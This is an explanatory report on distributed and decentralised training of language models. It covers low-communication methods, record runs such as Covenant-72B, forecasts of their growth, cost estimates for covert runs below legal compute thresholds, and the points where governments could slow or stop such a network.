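# How governments could halt AI training that is spread across many operators

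## How one AI model can be trained on machines owned by many parties

Distributed training means training one AI model on machines at several sites, which exchange results over a network during training. It is also called decentralised training when the machines belong to many independent owners. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, long had to be trained in a single data centre because their chips needed to exchange more data, more often, than an ordinary connection could carry. That constraint has loosened since 2023. Three young companies, Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI, have each trained a model with billions of parameters over the public internet, largely on hardware that outside contributors supplied.

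Much of the thinking about AI oversight assumes that training happens in a large data centre. A building with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, has an owner, and can be shut down by cutting its power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the word "shutdownability" for the option of switching off a model's training or use, and argues that decentralised training could erode it. How far it does so depends on what each machine holds, what it sends, how often and to whom.

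In this report, a training network is all the machines, software and people behind one distributed run. A node is a self-contained set of machines at one place in that network, and its operator is the person or firm that controls it. A coordinator is anyone who maintains the software, admits nodes, combines their results or pays their operators.

### What training does

A language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training sets these numbers, which usually start out random. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. The resulting list, with one entry per weight, is called the gradient. The optimiser, the part of the software that applies the changes, then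 adjusts all the weights slightly to complete one step. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which a stopped run can resume.

The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per weight and token to make the prediction and about four more to compute the gradient. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Because the formula doesn't depend on location, a rule that counts FLOP gives the same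 total whether a run takes place in one data center or across three continents, provided someone can add up the operations done at each site.

### Why one site was necessary

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many. In data parallelism, the simplest method, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different text. Before any copy takes its next step, the groups average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical. A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, so the groups exchange a file the size of the model at every step, which in a data centre can be every few hundred milliseconds.

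Data centres have special equipment to link their machines. *Agora*, the technical report on Pluralis's system (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside one server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. Internet links between volunteers carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers. A signal's round trip over the internet takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre.

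Training is also easily disrupted if every copy of the model must wait for every other, because one dead chip then holds up thousands. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights on 16,384 chips. It could tolerate them because it owned the cluster and could restart from the latest checkpoint on replacement hardware. A coordinator who relies on other people's machines can't count on having replacements, since operators may leave without notice.

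*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates the largest model for which plain data parallelism could work within consumer bandwidth limits. It assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits per second and allows ten minutes for each exchange, enough to carry 36,000 megabits. Half of that goes on sending and half on receiving, which leaves 18,000 megabits for the update itself. At 32 bits per number, this limits the model to about 560 million numbers, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. INTELLECT-1 is more than sixteen times larger than that.

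Even then, each step would include ten minutes spent only on exchanging gradients, which would add up to 444 days over 64,000 steps.

### One round of low-communication training

Low-communication training methods address this problem by letting the copies differ for a while. Each node works alone for many steps, then sends a compressed summary of what has changed. The best-known form comes from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that built on earlier work on training across mobile phones. A round, with the compression that later systems added, runs as follows.

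1. Every node starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each node trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps, with an ordinary optimiser. The copies drift apart, and node i ends with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, sums up everything the node has learned in the round, again as one number per weight.
4. The node compresses Δᵢ, for instance by rounding the numbers or dropping the small ones.
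5. The nodes exchange these differences, directly or through a server, and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k for k nodes.
6. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the old weights θ. In DiLoCo it also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds. The outcome is the new shared model, from which every node begins the next round.

The exchange and averaging together are the synchronisation. Between one synchronisation and the next, a node needs no contact with the others.

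In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, averaging copies of a model that had trained separately for hundreds of steps produced a good model. Eight nodes each trained a copy for 500 steps per round over 128 rounds, or 64,000 steps in all, starting from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of normal training. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training that used the same amount of computation and an exchange at every step. Starting from random weights instead raised perplexity by only about 0.1 points. Doubling the interval between exchanges to 1,000 steps was also tolerable, with perplexity 2.9% worse than with an exchange every 50 steps.

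These models were small, with 60 to 400 million weights, and adding nodes beyond eight improved results only slightly. The method also uses computation less efficiently than longer training on one machine. When the researchers trained a single copy for eight times as many steps, it reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Kryś and colleagues similarly note that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need.

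In the earlier example of a 600-million-weight model on a 60-megabit line, the machines exchanged results after each of the 64,000 steps. If each machine instead trains alone for 500 steps between exchanges, only 128 exchanges are needed. Each exchange still takes ten minutes, but the total wait falls from 444 days to about 21 hours. With so few exchanges, a coordinator can also accept longer ones, and so train a larger model on the same connection.

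Compression reduces the size of each exchange. *DiLoCo* reports it only in an appendix, where dropping half of the numbers made perplexity 0.39% worse. Later runs dropped far more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes Covenant AI's training of a 72-billion-weight model, in which each node sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The node stores what it leaves out and adds most of it to the next round's difference, so that a small but persistent change is eventually sent. With a factor of 146, Epoch AI's ten minutes would in principle be enough for a model of about 80 billion weights, if each node had only one update to send and one to receive.

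*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run in which the nodes worked alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges. This was a cautious choice compared with DiLoCo's 500 steps. The nodes then rounded each number in the update from 32 bits to 8 and passed the results around a ring. Epoch AI gives the exchange time as 7 minutes. The technical report gives a median of 103 seconds when all nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included, and 469 seconds across North America, Europe and Asia. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps cut traffic by a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers cut it by another factor of 4, for a 400-fold reduction overall.

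| Run | Steps alone per round | Reduction in size of each update | Time working | Time exchanging | Share of time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, three continents (2024) | 100 | 4-fold | 38 min | about 8 min | 83% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 30 | 146-fold | 20 min | 70 s | 94.5% |

The later run trained a model seven times the size and synchronised after fewer steps, yet it lost less time. Most of that gain came from compression. Newer variants aim to reduce the time nodes spend waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo*, a 2025 follow-up by members of the same group, sends the model's weights in portions while the nodes keep training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets nodes run at their own pace and, as Rahman explains, combines their updates once enough have arrived.

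### Splitting the model itself

All of this works only if every node can hold the whole model, which takes a lot of hardware. Each participant in Covenant-72B, for example, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Pluralis used a different approach that suits the graphics cards in home computers.

Its system, Agora, splits the model into successive stages. In the run that Avraham and colleagues report, a model of 8.6 billion weights was split into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held one. A separate program, which needs no graphics card and holds no weights, sends a piece of text to a machine with the first stage, passes the intermediate result to a machine with the second, and so on to the last, where the error is computed. The program then works back through the stages so that each machine can compute the gradient for its own stage. Many machines hold copies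 of the same stage, and they average their weights from time to time, much as DiLoCo's nodes do. The difficulty is that data must move between stages constantly instead of once per round. Pluralis made this traffic manageable by compressing the intermediate results about a hundredfold.

In this design, a contributor who leaves with a copy of their machine's contents has only one of the model's seven stages, which is useless alone. Avraham and colleagues make the stronger claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but their own description of the run gives some reason to doubt it. Pluralis's machines saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage so that newcomers could load them, and whoever controls that storage could presumably put the seven stages together. The company also ran the gatekeeper that admitted machines, and only its own nodes did the averaging. Avraham and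 colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" in this respect, though they still aim for a protocol without central orchestration.

Later phases of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across machines than the first. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem and the software rewards the better ones. Most machines only have to run a recent copy of the model and return its attempts, and Epoch AI notes that the copy may be several training steps out of date.

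### Who owns the machines, and who knows about them

The same methods are used in quite different arrangements, one of which is a single firm training a model across several sites. The firm usually does this to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, and it can be easier to find that much power in several places than in one. They name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of Decoupled DiLoCo on a model with 12 billion weights, across four regions of the United States connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A government that wants to stop such a run can address one company, however far apart the sites are.

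Some models are trained on public networks of independent operators. Thirty providers contributed machines to INTELLECT-1, and anyone could follow its progress on a public website, but Prime Intellect decided who could take part. For Covenant-72B, anyone with suitable hardware could register through a blockchain, and software scored each contribution to decide which ones to use. Participants in a public network may still be anonymous. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants in Covenant-72B but could track them only by blockchain identifiers, which can change hands. Even INTELLECT-1's report lists many of its contributors under online handles.

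In a concealed network, the operators hide that it exists or what it is for. None of the runs described so far is of this kind. Rahman models the threat of a single well-funded developer spreading its hardware over many small sites to avoid notice, so a concealed network may have only one owner.

Researchers do not agree on terminology. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinating entity, and use "decentralised" for training on community-provided machines without such an entity. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) distinguishes "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralisation, with Llama 3 and INTELLECT-1 as the respective examples. The stricter definition of "decentralised" is hard to apply, because Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol has yet become fully decentralised, and a company was in charge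 of INTELLECT-1, their own example. The number of owners and the presence of a coordinator are separate facts, and each affects whom a government can approach. It is more practical to call all such training distributed, to call it decentralised when the machines have many independent operators, and to ask in each case what the coordinator does.

### Legal status

A training run's legal status does not depend on whether its network is public. The law may leave the run alone, attach duties to it, or forbid it. Most existing rules that attach duties set a threshold in FLOP. Rahman lists the main ones: the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order also required developers to report runs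 above 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these rules bans training, but an international agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would prohibit initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and permit those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the enacted rules. Under the proposed agreement, it would need monitoring, and a run using a little more than twice as much compute would be illegal, even with the same machines and software. A network with nodes in several countries may also have a different legal status in each.

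Training can be open or secretive, and either kind can be lawful or unlawful. Firms often keep the location of their data centres confidential for commercial reasons, which is secretive but lawful. A network could also publish its code, its progress and its list of nodes while exceeding a legal limit, because its organisers dispute the law or believe it can't be enforced against them. The two cases that matter most for enforcement are the open lawful network, which operates publicly and breaks no law where it runs, and the covert network, which hides, usually because the training is forbidden. The authorities know where to find an open lawful network but may have no legal grounds to seize anything. They usually have grounds to act against a covert network, but they have to find it first.

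### Slowing a run, stopping it and removing the weights

Taking away some of a training run's nodes, or some of their bandwidth, slows the run but does not necessarily stop it. In one of the DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues changed the number of nodes partway through and found that the final model's quality depended on the total amount of computation and hardly at all on when that computation was done. Within limits, then, a network that loses machines needs more time but does not have to restart training.

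A run stops when no group of nodes is still training and synchronising, but it can resume if someone has a checkpoint (a saved copy) and machines to load it on. When INTELLECT-1 lost four of its twelve nodes at once and training became unstable, Prime Intellect resumed from a checkpoint. A coordinator whose servers were seized by police could do the same elsewhere if a checkpoint survived.

Removing the weights is harder still, because in DiLoCo and its descendants every node receives the complete model at the start of every round. A network of twenty nodes therefore holds at least twenty copies, each controlled by a different operator. Anyone who holds an unfinished model can run it or train it further on other machines. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI both published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights, and after such a release people outside the network can hold copies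 too.

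## How large these networks are and how large they could become

Covenant-72B, the largest completed decentralised run with published results, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading models. How fast that gap could close depends mostly on who supplies the chips. An open network has to attract contributors, whereas a rich developer who wants to hide a run can buy the hardware and spread it out.

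### The record runs

INTELLECT-1 was trained in late 2024 on at most 14 nodes and 112 H100 chips at a time. Epoch AI rates it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period that used a similar amount of computation. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B and several other models with the same software, and the table gives the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The FLOP figures are calculated with the 6ND formula, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

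| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% |
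| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better on this exam than K2 and Llama 2 70B, two models of similar size trained in data centres. Much of this result was due to the choice of training text. Covenant-72B scored 62.5% before a short final phase of training on higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions, raised its score to 67.1%. K2 and Llama 2 70B still did better on two tests of everyday reasoning. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while K2's chat version solved 79.0%.

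Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in data and training recipes. It is still good evidence that training over the internet does not ruin a model. But Covenant-72B only matches Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so it is years behind the leading commercial systems.

### Who took part in Covenant-72B

Some accounts of the run mention about 20 participants and others more than 70. Both numbers come from Lidin and colleagues, but they measure different things. At each synchronisation, the software merged updates from at most 20 participants, and from 16.9 on average. An average of 24.4 were at work, so that a replacement was ready when someone dropped out. At least 70 different participants contributed at some point during the run. At the minimum of eight B200 chips each, 20 participants would have 160 chips.

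The organisers sometimes found it hard to get even 20 participants. Partway through, participation was so low that they had to lengthen the training schedule to process the planned amount of text.

It is less clear whose machines these were. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners "on home internet connections". Lidin and colleagues don't say this. They refer to ordinary internet links, and their timing figures assume at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, which a good home connection can provide. But a server with eight B200s is data-centre equipment that few people keep at home, so most of the machines were probably in commercial facilities. Whether the participants owned or rented them is unknown.

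Pluralis is more open about its mix of hardware. According to its *What is Agora?*, its runs combine home graphics cards, machines from large cloud providers and capacity from small operators who rent out hardware through online marketplaces. In its 8.6-billion-weight run, Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributor nodes over 40 days, most of them with consumer cards. Yet at one moment during that run, Pluralis' public dashboard attributed 92% of the network's computing capacity to machines that the company itself operated. The share may have been lower at other times, but the figure shows that a network with many contributors can still depend heavily on one company.

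### Claims of larger runs

Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted its run, in April 2026. A developer known as Const then relaunched Subnet 3, the part of Bittensor that had paid for the training, under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that he aimed to train a model with a trillion weights. The subnet was then working on one with a billion. BlockEden.xyz gives the planned duration as about four weeks.

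The subnet released a far smaller model that August. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's published description, lists 8.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the announced size. Participants competed to improve the model rather than training it together. Each took the current leading version, trained it alone by any method, and submitted the result. If the result predicted text better than the leader by a set margin, it became the new leader. In 70 days the subnet held 2,163 such contests, and 203 produced a new leader.

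The resulting model may still be better than Covenant-72B, averaging 62.3% on eleven tests against 57.6%. Nobody has independently reproduced those scores, and the description does not establish whether the training text contained test questions. The total FLOP is also unknown, because participants chose their own hardware and training time. This kind of relay needs no synchronisation, and a regulator would have to add up the work of many separate people to measure its total compute.

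Pluralis completed its runs, but they were small. Its 8.6-billion-weight model, from May 2026, trained on about 530 billion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1's total. In September 2026 the company tested a new version of its system by training a 13-billion-weight model on only 62 billion tokens. The number of participants is a poor guide to the amount of computation. A 2025 run involved more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, by Pluralis's count, but used less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

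Other groups claim larger models, but on the published figures Covenant-72B still holds the record for computation. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that in July 2025 it trained a model with 107 billion weights, using a method it had developed with China Mobile, and calls this the largest decentralised model on record. It compares the model with Covenant-72B only by number of weights, which does not determine how much training a model received. In March 2026 the company announced that it had begun training the model again in public and would release the weights at the end. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that another Bittensor group, Chutes, demonstrated the training of a 176-billion-weight model across four nodes. A demonstration can show that a model of that size fits on the network without a full training run. In late September 2026 Chutes announced a run with 8 billion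 weights on gaming cards, at a cost of $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main obstacle to growth. INTELLECT-1 compressed its updates only lightly, and stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. A larger model should also train on proportionately more text, so the computation could grow 64-fold. Exchanging updates while the nodes keep training might allow a further fourfold increase.

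Covenant-72B partly confirms this. Its model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 but was trained on hardly any more text, so total computation grew eightfold instead of the roughly fiftyfold expected if the text had grown in proportion. Better methods allowed a larger run than the available chips could carry out.

The forecast therefore depends on how much hardware these networks can attract. Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall recently grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

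Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. There are plenty of chips in principle, since the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and the largest single data centre held less than 2% of them. But most belong to firms that have their own uses for them, so Epoch AI looks instead at how many chips earlier networks of independent operators managed to gather.

Epoch AI concludes from two existing computing networks that the largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more computation. The first is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The other is Bitcoin, whose operators have invested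 about $30 billion in equipment. The same sum would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison. Folding@home's volunteers ran separate simulations, and their computers did not need to hold a large model in memory or wait for one another. Bitcoin pays its operators automatically, in a currency they can sell, and its specialised machines cannot train language models. The upper end of the range is best read as how much hardware people have once built for money. To attract $30 billion of hardware, a training network would need a comparable way to reward its operators, which is difficult if it gives its models away.

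### Will they reach the frontier?

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training will not match the largest runs this decade. Evidence since December 2025 and arithmetic on the forecast's own figures both support this conclusion.

The compute used in the largest decentralized training run grew eightfold in about 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year. Frontier training compute has grown at least as fast, so at that pace decentralized runs would never catch up. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could restore the earlier rate of 20-fold a year. But that rate would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026, five times the compute of Covenant-72B.

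The starting point also looks lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But Lidin and colleagues report about 6,190 rounds with 20 minutes of computing in each, or 86 days in total. Dividing the run's total computation by that time gives 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make a leading data centre more than 4,000 times faster. The lower speed also fits the forecast better. The forecast's lower limit is 30-fold growth, and Folding@home's peak was 37 times the lower speed but less than three times Epoch AI's figure.

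The networks would also run out of room to grow sooner than Epoch AI expects. It expects the present rate of 20-fold a year to last three to six years, but at that rate even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest that the Bitcoin comparison allows, would stop being exceptional long before 2030.

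All of this assumes that the largest developers keep growing. If governments halted the largest runs, the frontier would stop moving, and a network a thousand times smaller could reach it in a little over two years if it grew 20-fold a year, or a little over four if it grew fivefold. The halt might also deter contributors, or attract people who wanted to defy it. Epoch AI considers neither possibility in its forecast, but it does warn that decentralised projects limit which models can be regulated if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres.

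### What a well-funded developer could do

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks instead what a rich developer could achieve in secret. In his scenario, every node stays at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which the international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration. The nodes connect at 100 megabits per second, and the training run can take up to two years. Rahman built a simulator to estimate the cheapest hardware that could complete the run.

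| Computation to reach | Rule with that threshold | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in a well-planned data-centre run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed international agreement | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first of these networks overshoots its target slightly, which is why its equivalent is above 10²⁴. From the second row to the third, the computation grows tenfold and the cost more than a hundredfold, because small nodes become less and less efficient as their number rises. The simulator represents the loss in two steps:

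C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations that the chips perform for training. Multiplying it by η, a factor between 0 and 1, gives the number that a single data centre would have needed for the same progress. Long intervals between synchronisations reduce the useful work by 2 to 10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different text, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the useful work. Epoch AI's rougher estimate of the same effect is that training on eight nodes instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computation, which would extrapolate to six times as much on 10,000 nodes.

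The second factor, χ, accounts for the limited memory of small nodes. Each amount of computation has an ideal ratio of training text to model size, known as the Chinchilla ratio after the DeepMind model used to demonstrate it. Small nodes cannot hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is ideal. In the most expensive case, this leaves only 21% of C_local. The developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware and get a model about as good as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce in a data centre, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. Rahman considers χ too harsh for moderate imbalances, because developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to run. In this case, however, the imbalance is large, with a ratio of text to weights 51 times the ideal.

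The quality of the model doesn't matter for a legal threshold, however. The targets in the table refer to C_local, after the first deduction, so the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a target of 10²⁵. A rule that counts operations would apply much earlier in the run, so a developer could cross the legal threshold for less than $31 million.

### How far to trust the estimates

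The simulator's efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The simulator did well when checked against Covenant-72B, a run at an intermediate scale. The real network compressed its updates far more than Rahman had assumed, with little apparent harm. He then adjusted the simulator to match, so the run no longer counts as an independent test. He also takes Covenant-72B's good scores against Llama 2 as confirmation, although differences in training text could explain them.

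Slow connections greatly increase the hardware cost. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would require $13 million in hardware at 1 gigabit per second, $119 million at 30 megabits per second, and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second.

Several assumptions favour the developer, including the two-year limit on a training run. Rahman derives this limit from a formula that caps a run's length at the point where a later run, with better hardware, better software and a bigger budget, would overtake it. At today's rates of progress, the formula gives about four and a half months. It gives two years only if an international agreement has slowed all three trends. Rahman argues that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. That cannot be true of the cheapest networks, which barely reach their targets in two years and would need at least four times the hardware to reach them in six months.

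The supply of text is another difficulty. Rahman writes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. His figures for the 10²⁶ case imply more than 200 trillion tokens, about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. The developer would have to repeat much of the text, with less benefit each time.

Rahman considers the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain. With more cautious assumptions about splitting a model across nodes, the quality-adjusted result for a network of 2,000 nodes falls by almost half. The two lower estimates are more reliable because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only about twice the training compute of Covenant-72B, and one of 10²⁵ about 20 times.

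Epoch AI and Rahman can therefore both be right. Epoch AI estimates how much hardware independent contributors are likely to pool and compares it with frontier training runs, which keep growing. Rahman assumes the funding is available and compares the training it would buy with fixed legal thresholds. Open networks could also reach those thresholds, but later. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B's level, an open network would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028, while still far behind the largest commercial runs.

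## Where a training network can be interrupted

A training network needs chips, a place to house them, electricity, internet connections, coordinating software, storage, people to maintain it and usually payment. Different parties control these things, and a government that persuades or compels one of them may slow or stop the run. No government is publicly known to have tried this on a decentralised run, so the effects in the table are inferred from how the software works.

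| What the network needs | Who controls it | If withdrawn: first hours | If withdrawn: following weeks | How the network recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Operators; for new chips, makers and dealers | Affected nodes drop out; a sales ban has no effect | Slower run; under a sales ban, fewer replacements | Recruits other operators |
| Hosting and cloud accounts | Data-centre landlords and cloud companies | All nodes at that provider stop together | Slower run | Rents elsewhere and reloads the model |
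| Electricity | Utilities and landlords | The node stops, but its saved files survive | Slower run | Generator or new site |
| Internet connections | Internet providers | The node trains alone and cannot deliver its update | The node falls behind the shared model | Another provider, or a mobile or satellite link |
| Coordinating software and storage | The coordinator and the firms that host its servers | No synchronisation and no new nodes | The run stays stopped until someone rebuilds the service | New servers, a copy of the code and a checkpoint |
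| Payments or tokens | Whoever runs the payment system | Little, since the machines keep working | Paid operators leave | Another payer or currency, or volunteers |
| People | The coordinator's staff and outside developers | Little, if the software runs unattended | Faults go unrepaired and recruitment stops | Someone else who knows the code takes over |
| Published weights | Nobody, once others have copies | None | None | Nothing to recover |

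Cutting off electricity is effective against a large data centre but much less so against small sites. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the power draw of 350,000 H100 chips as 0.24 gigawatts, or just under 700 watts each. A site with 16 of these chips would therefore need about 11 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. A utility can disconnect such a site like any other customer, but stopping a network of 100 sites would take 100 disconnections, and in a shared building the neighbours would lose power too.

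A cloud company can switch off every machine on an account within minutes by closing the account. If many of a training network's operators rent from the same company, that company can remove them all with one decision.

A ban on new chip sales does not stop a run in progress, but it makes lost nodes harder to replace. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. Rahman also reviews a proposal for chips that work only while they hold a time-limited licence from an authority. The authority could switch off many nodes at once by refusing renewals, but this would not affect chips sold without the feature.

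### The arithmetic of lost nodes

Suppose a network of 100 equal nodes needs 100 days to train a model, or 10,000 node-days of work. By day 40 it has done 4,000 and has 6,000 left. If it loses 30 nodes that day, the other 70 need about 86 more days instead of 60. If it loses 90, the last ten need 600. For a network of N nodes that loses k of them,

remaining time = planned remaining time × N / (N − k).

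The delay grows slowly at first and then very fast as more nodes are removed. Removing half the nodes only doubles the remaining training time, to 120 days, whereas raising the number removed from 90 to 95 adds another 600 days. An authority that can reach only the nodes in its own country may therefore cause little delay if most nodes are abroad.

A delay effectively stops a training run if it makes the run too long to be useful, and that limit depends on how fast the rest of the field is progressing. At today's rates of progress, Rahman's limit is about four and a half months. If the example network lost 40 nodes, the run would take 140 days and pass that limit. But if an international agreement had slowed progress, the limit would be about two years, and the run would stay within it even if the network lost 90 nodes and took 640 days. Removing nodes would therefore be less likely to stop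 a run under such an agreement, which is when governments would be trying hardest to stop one.

The formula assumes that nobody replaces the lost nodes. If 30 replacements join after ten days, the network has lost 300 node-days and finishes only three days late. Covenant-72B kept spare participants working so that they could replace any that left, so losing a few would not necessarily have slowed the run.

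It also assumes that each node contributes equally to progress, but small networks waste less work than large ones. For a model with 160 billion weights, Rahman estimates that 34 nodes work at 37% efficiency and seven nodes at 60%. Cutting the network from 34 nodes to seven would remove 79% of the hardware but only about two-thirds of the useful work.

Nodes can also differ greatly in size. At one point, Pluralis's own machines supplied 92% of its network's capacity. Losing them then would have made the remaining work take more than twelve times as long, even if every volunteer had stayed. An authority would do better to look for the largest operators than to count nodes.

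### Software that expects failures

In the original DiLoCo, all nodes wait for one another at each synchronisation, so a node that drops out can delay the rest until the software detects its absence. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google system designed to remove that wait. The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a complete copy of the model. The learners communicate with a central program called the syncer.

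In most of the tests, the syncer waited until one learner had sent an update, allowed a short grace period for others, and then combined the updates it had received. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text and ignores any that are missing. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current state from another learner and resumes training.

To test this, the team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With eight learners, 88% of the cluster's capacity went into useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when software could shrink and regrow the cluster around failures. Model quality was nearly the same. After training on a trillion tokens, a 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 69.7 for the conventional method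 under the same failures.

A government should not read the 88% as a forecast. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the simulated failures struck at random and the lost chips came back, whereas police would choose which machines to take and would keep them. The design still matters for enforcement, because losing one learner no longer interrupts the others and new ones can join during the run. Another test started with four learners and intermittently added up to twelve more, which cut the training time by 38%. If the coordinator can find replacements, taking nodes one at a time does little more than delay the training.

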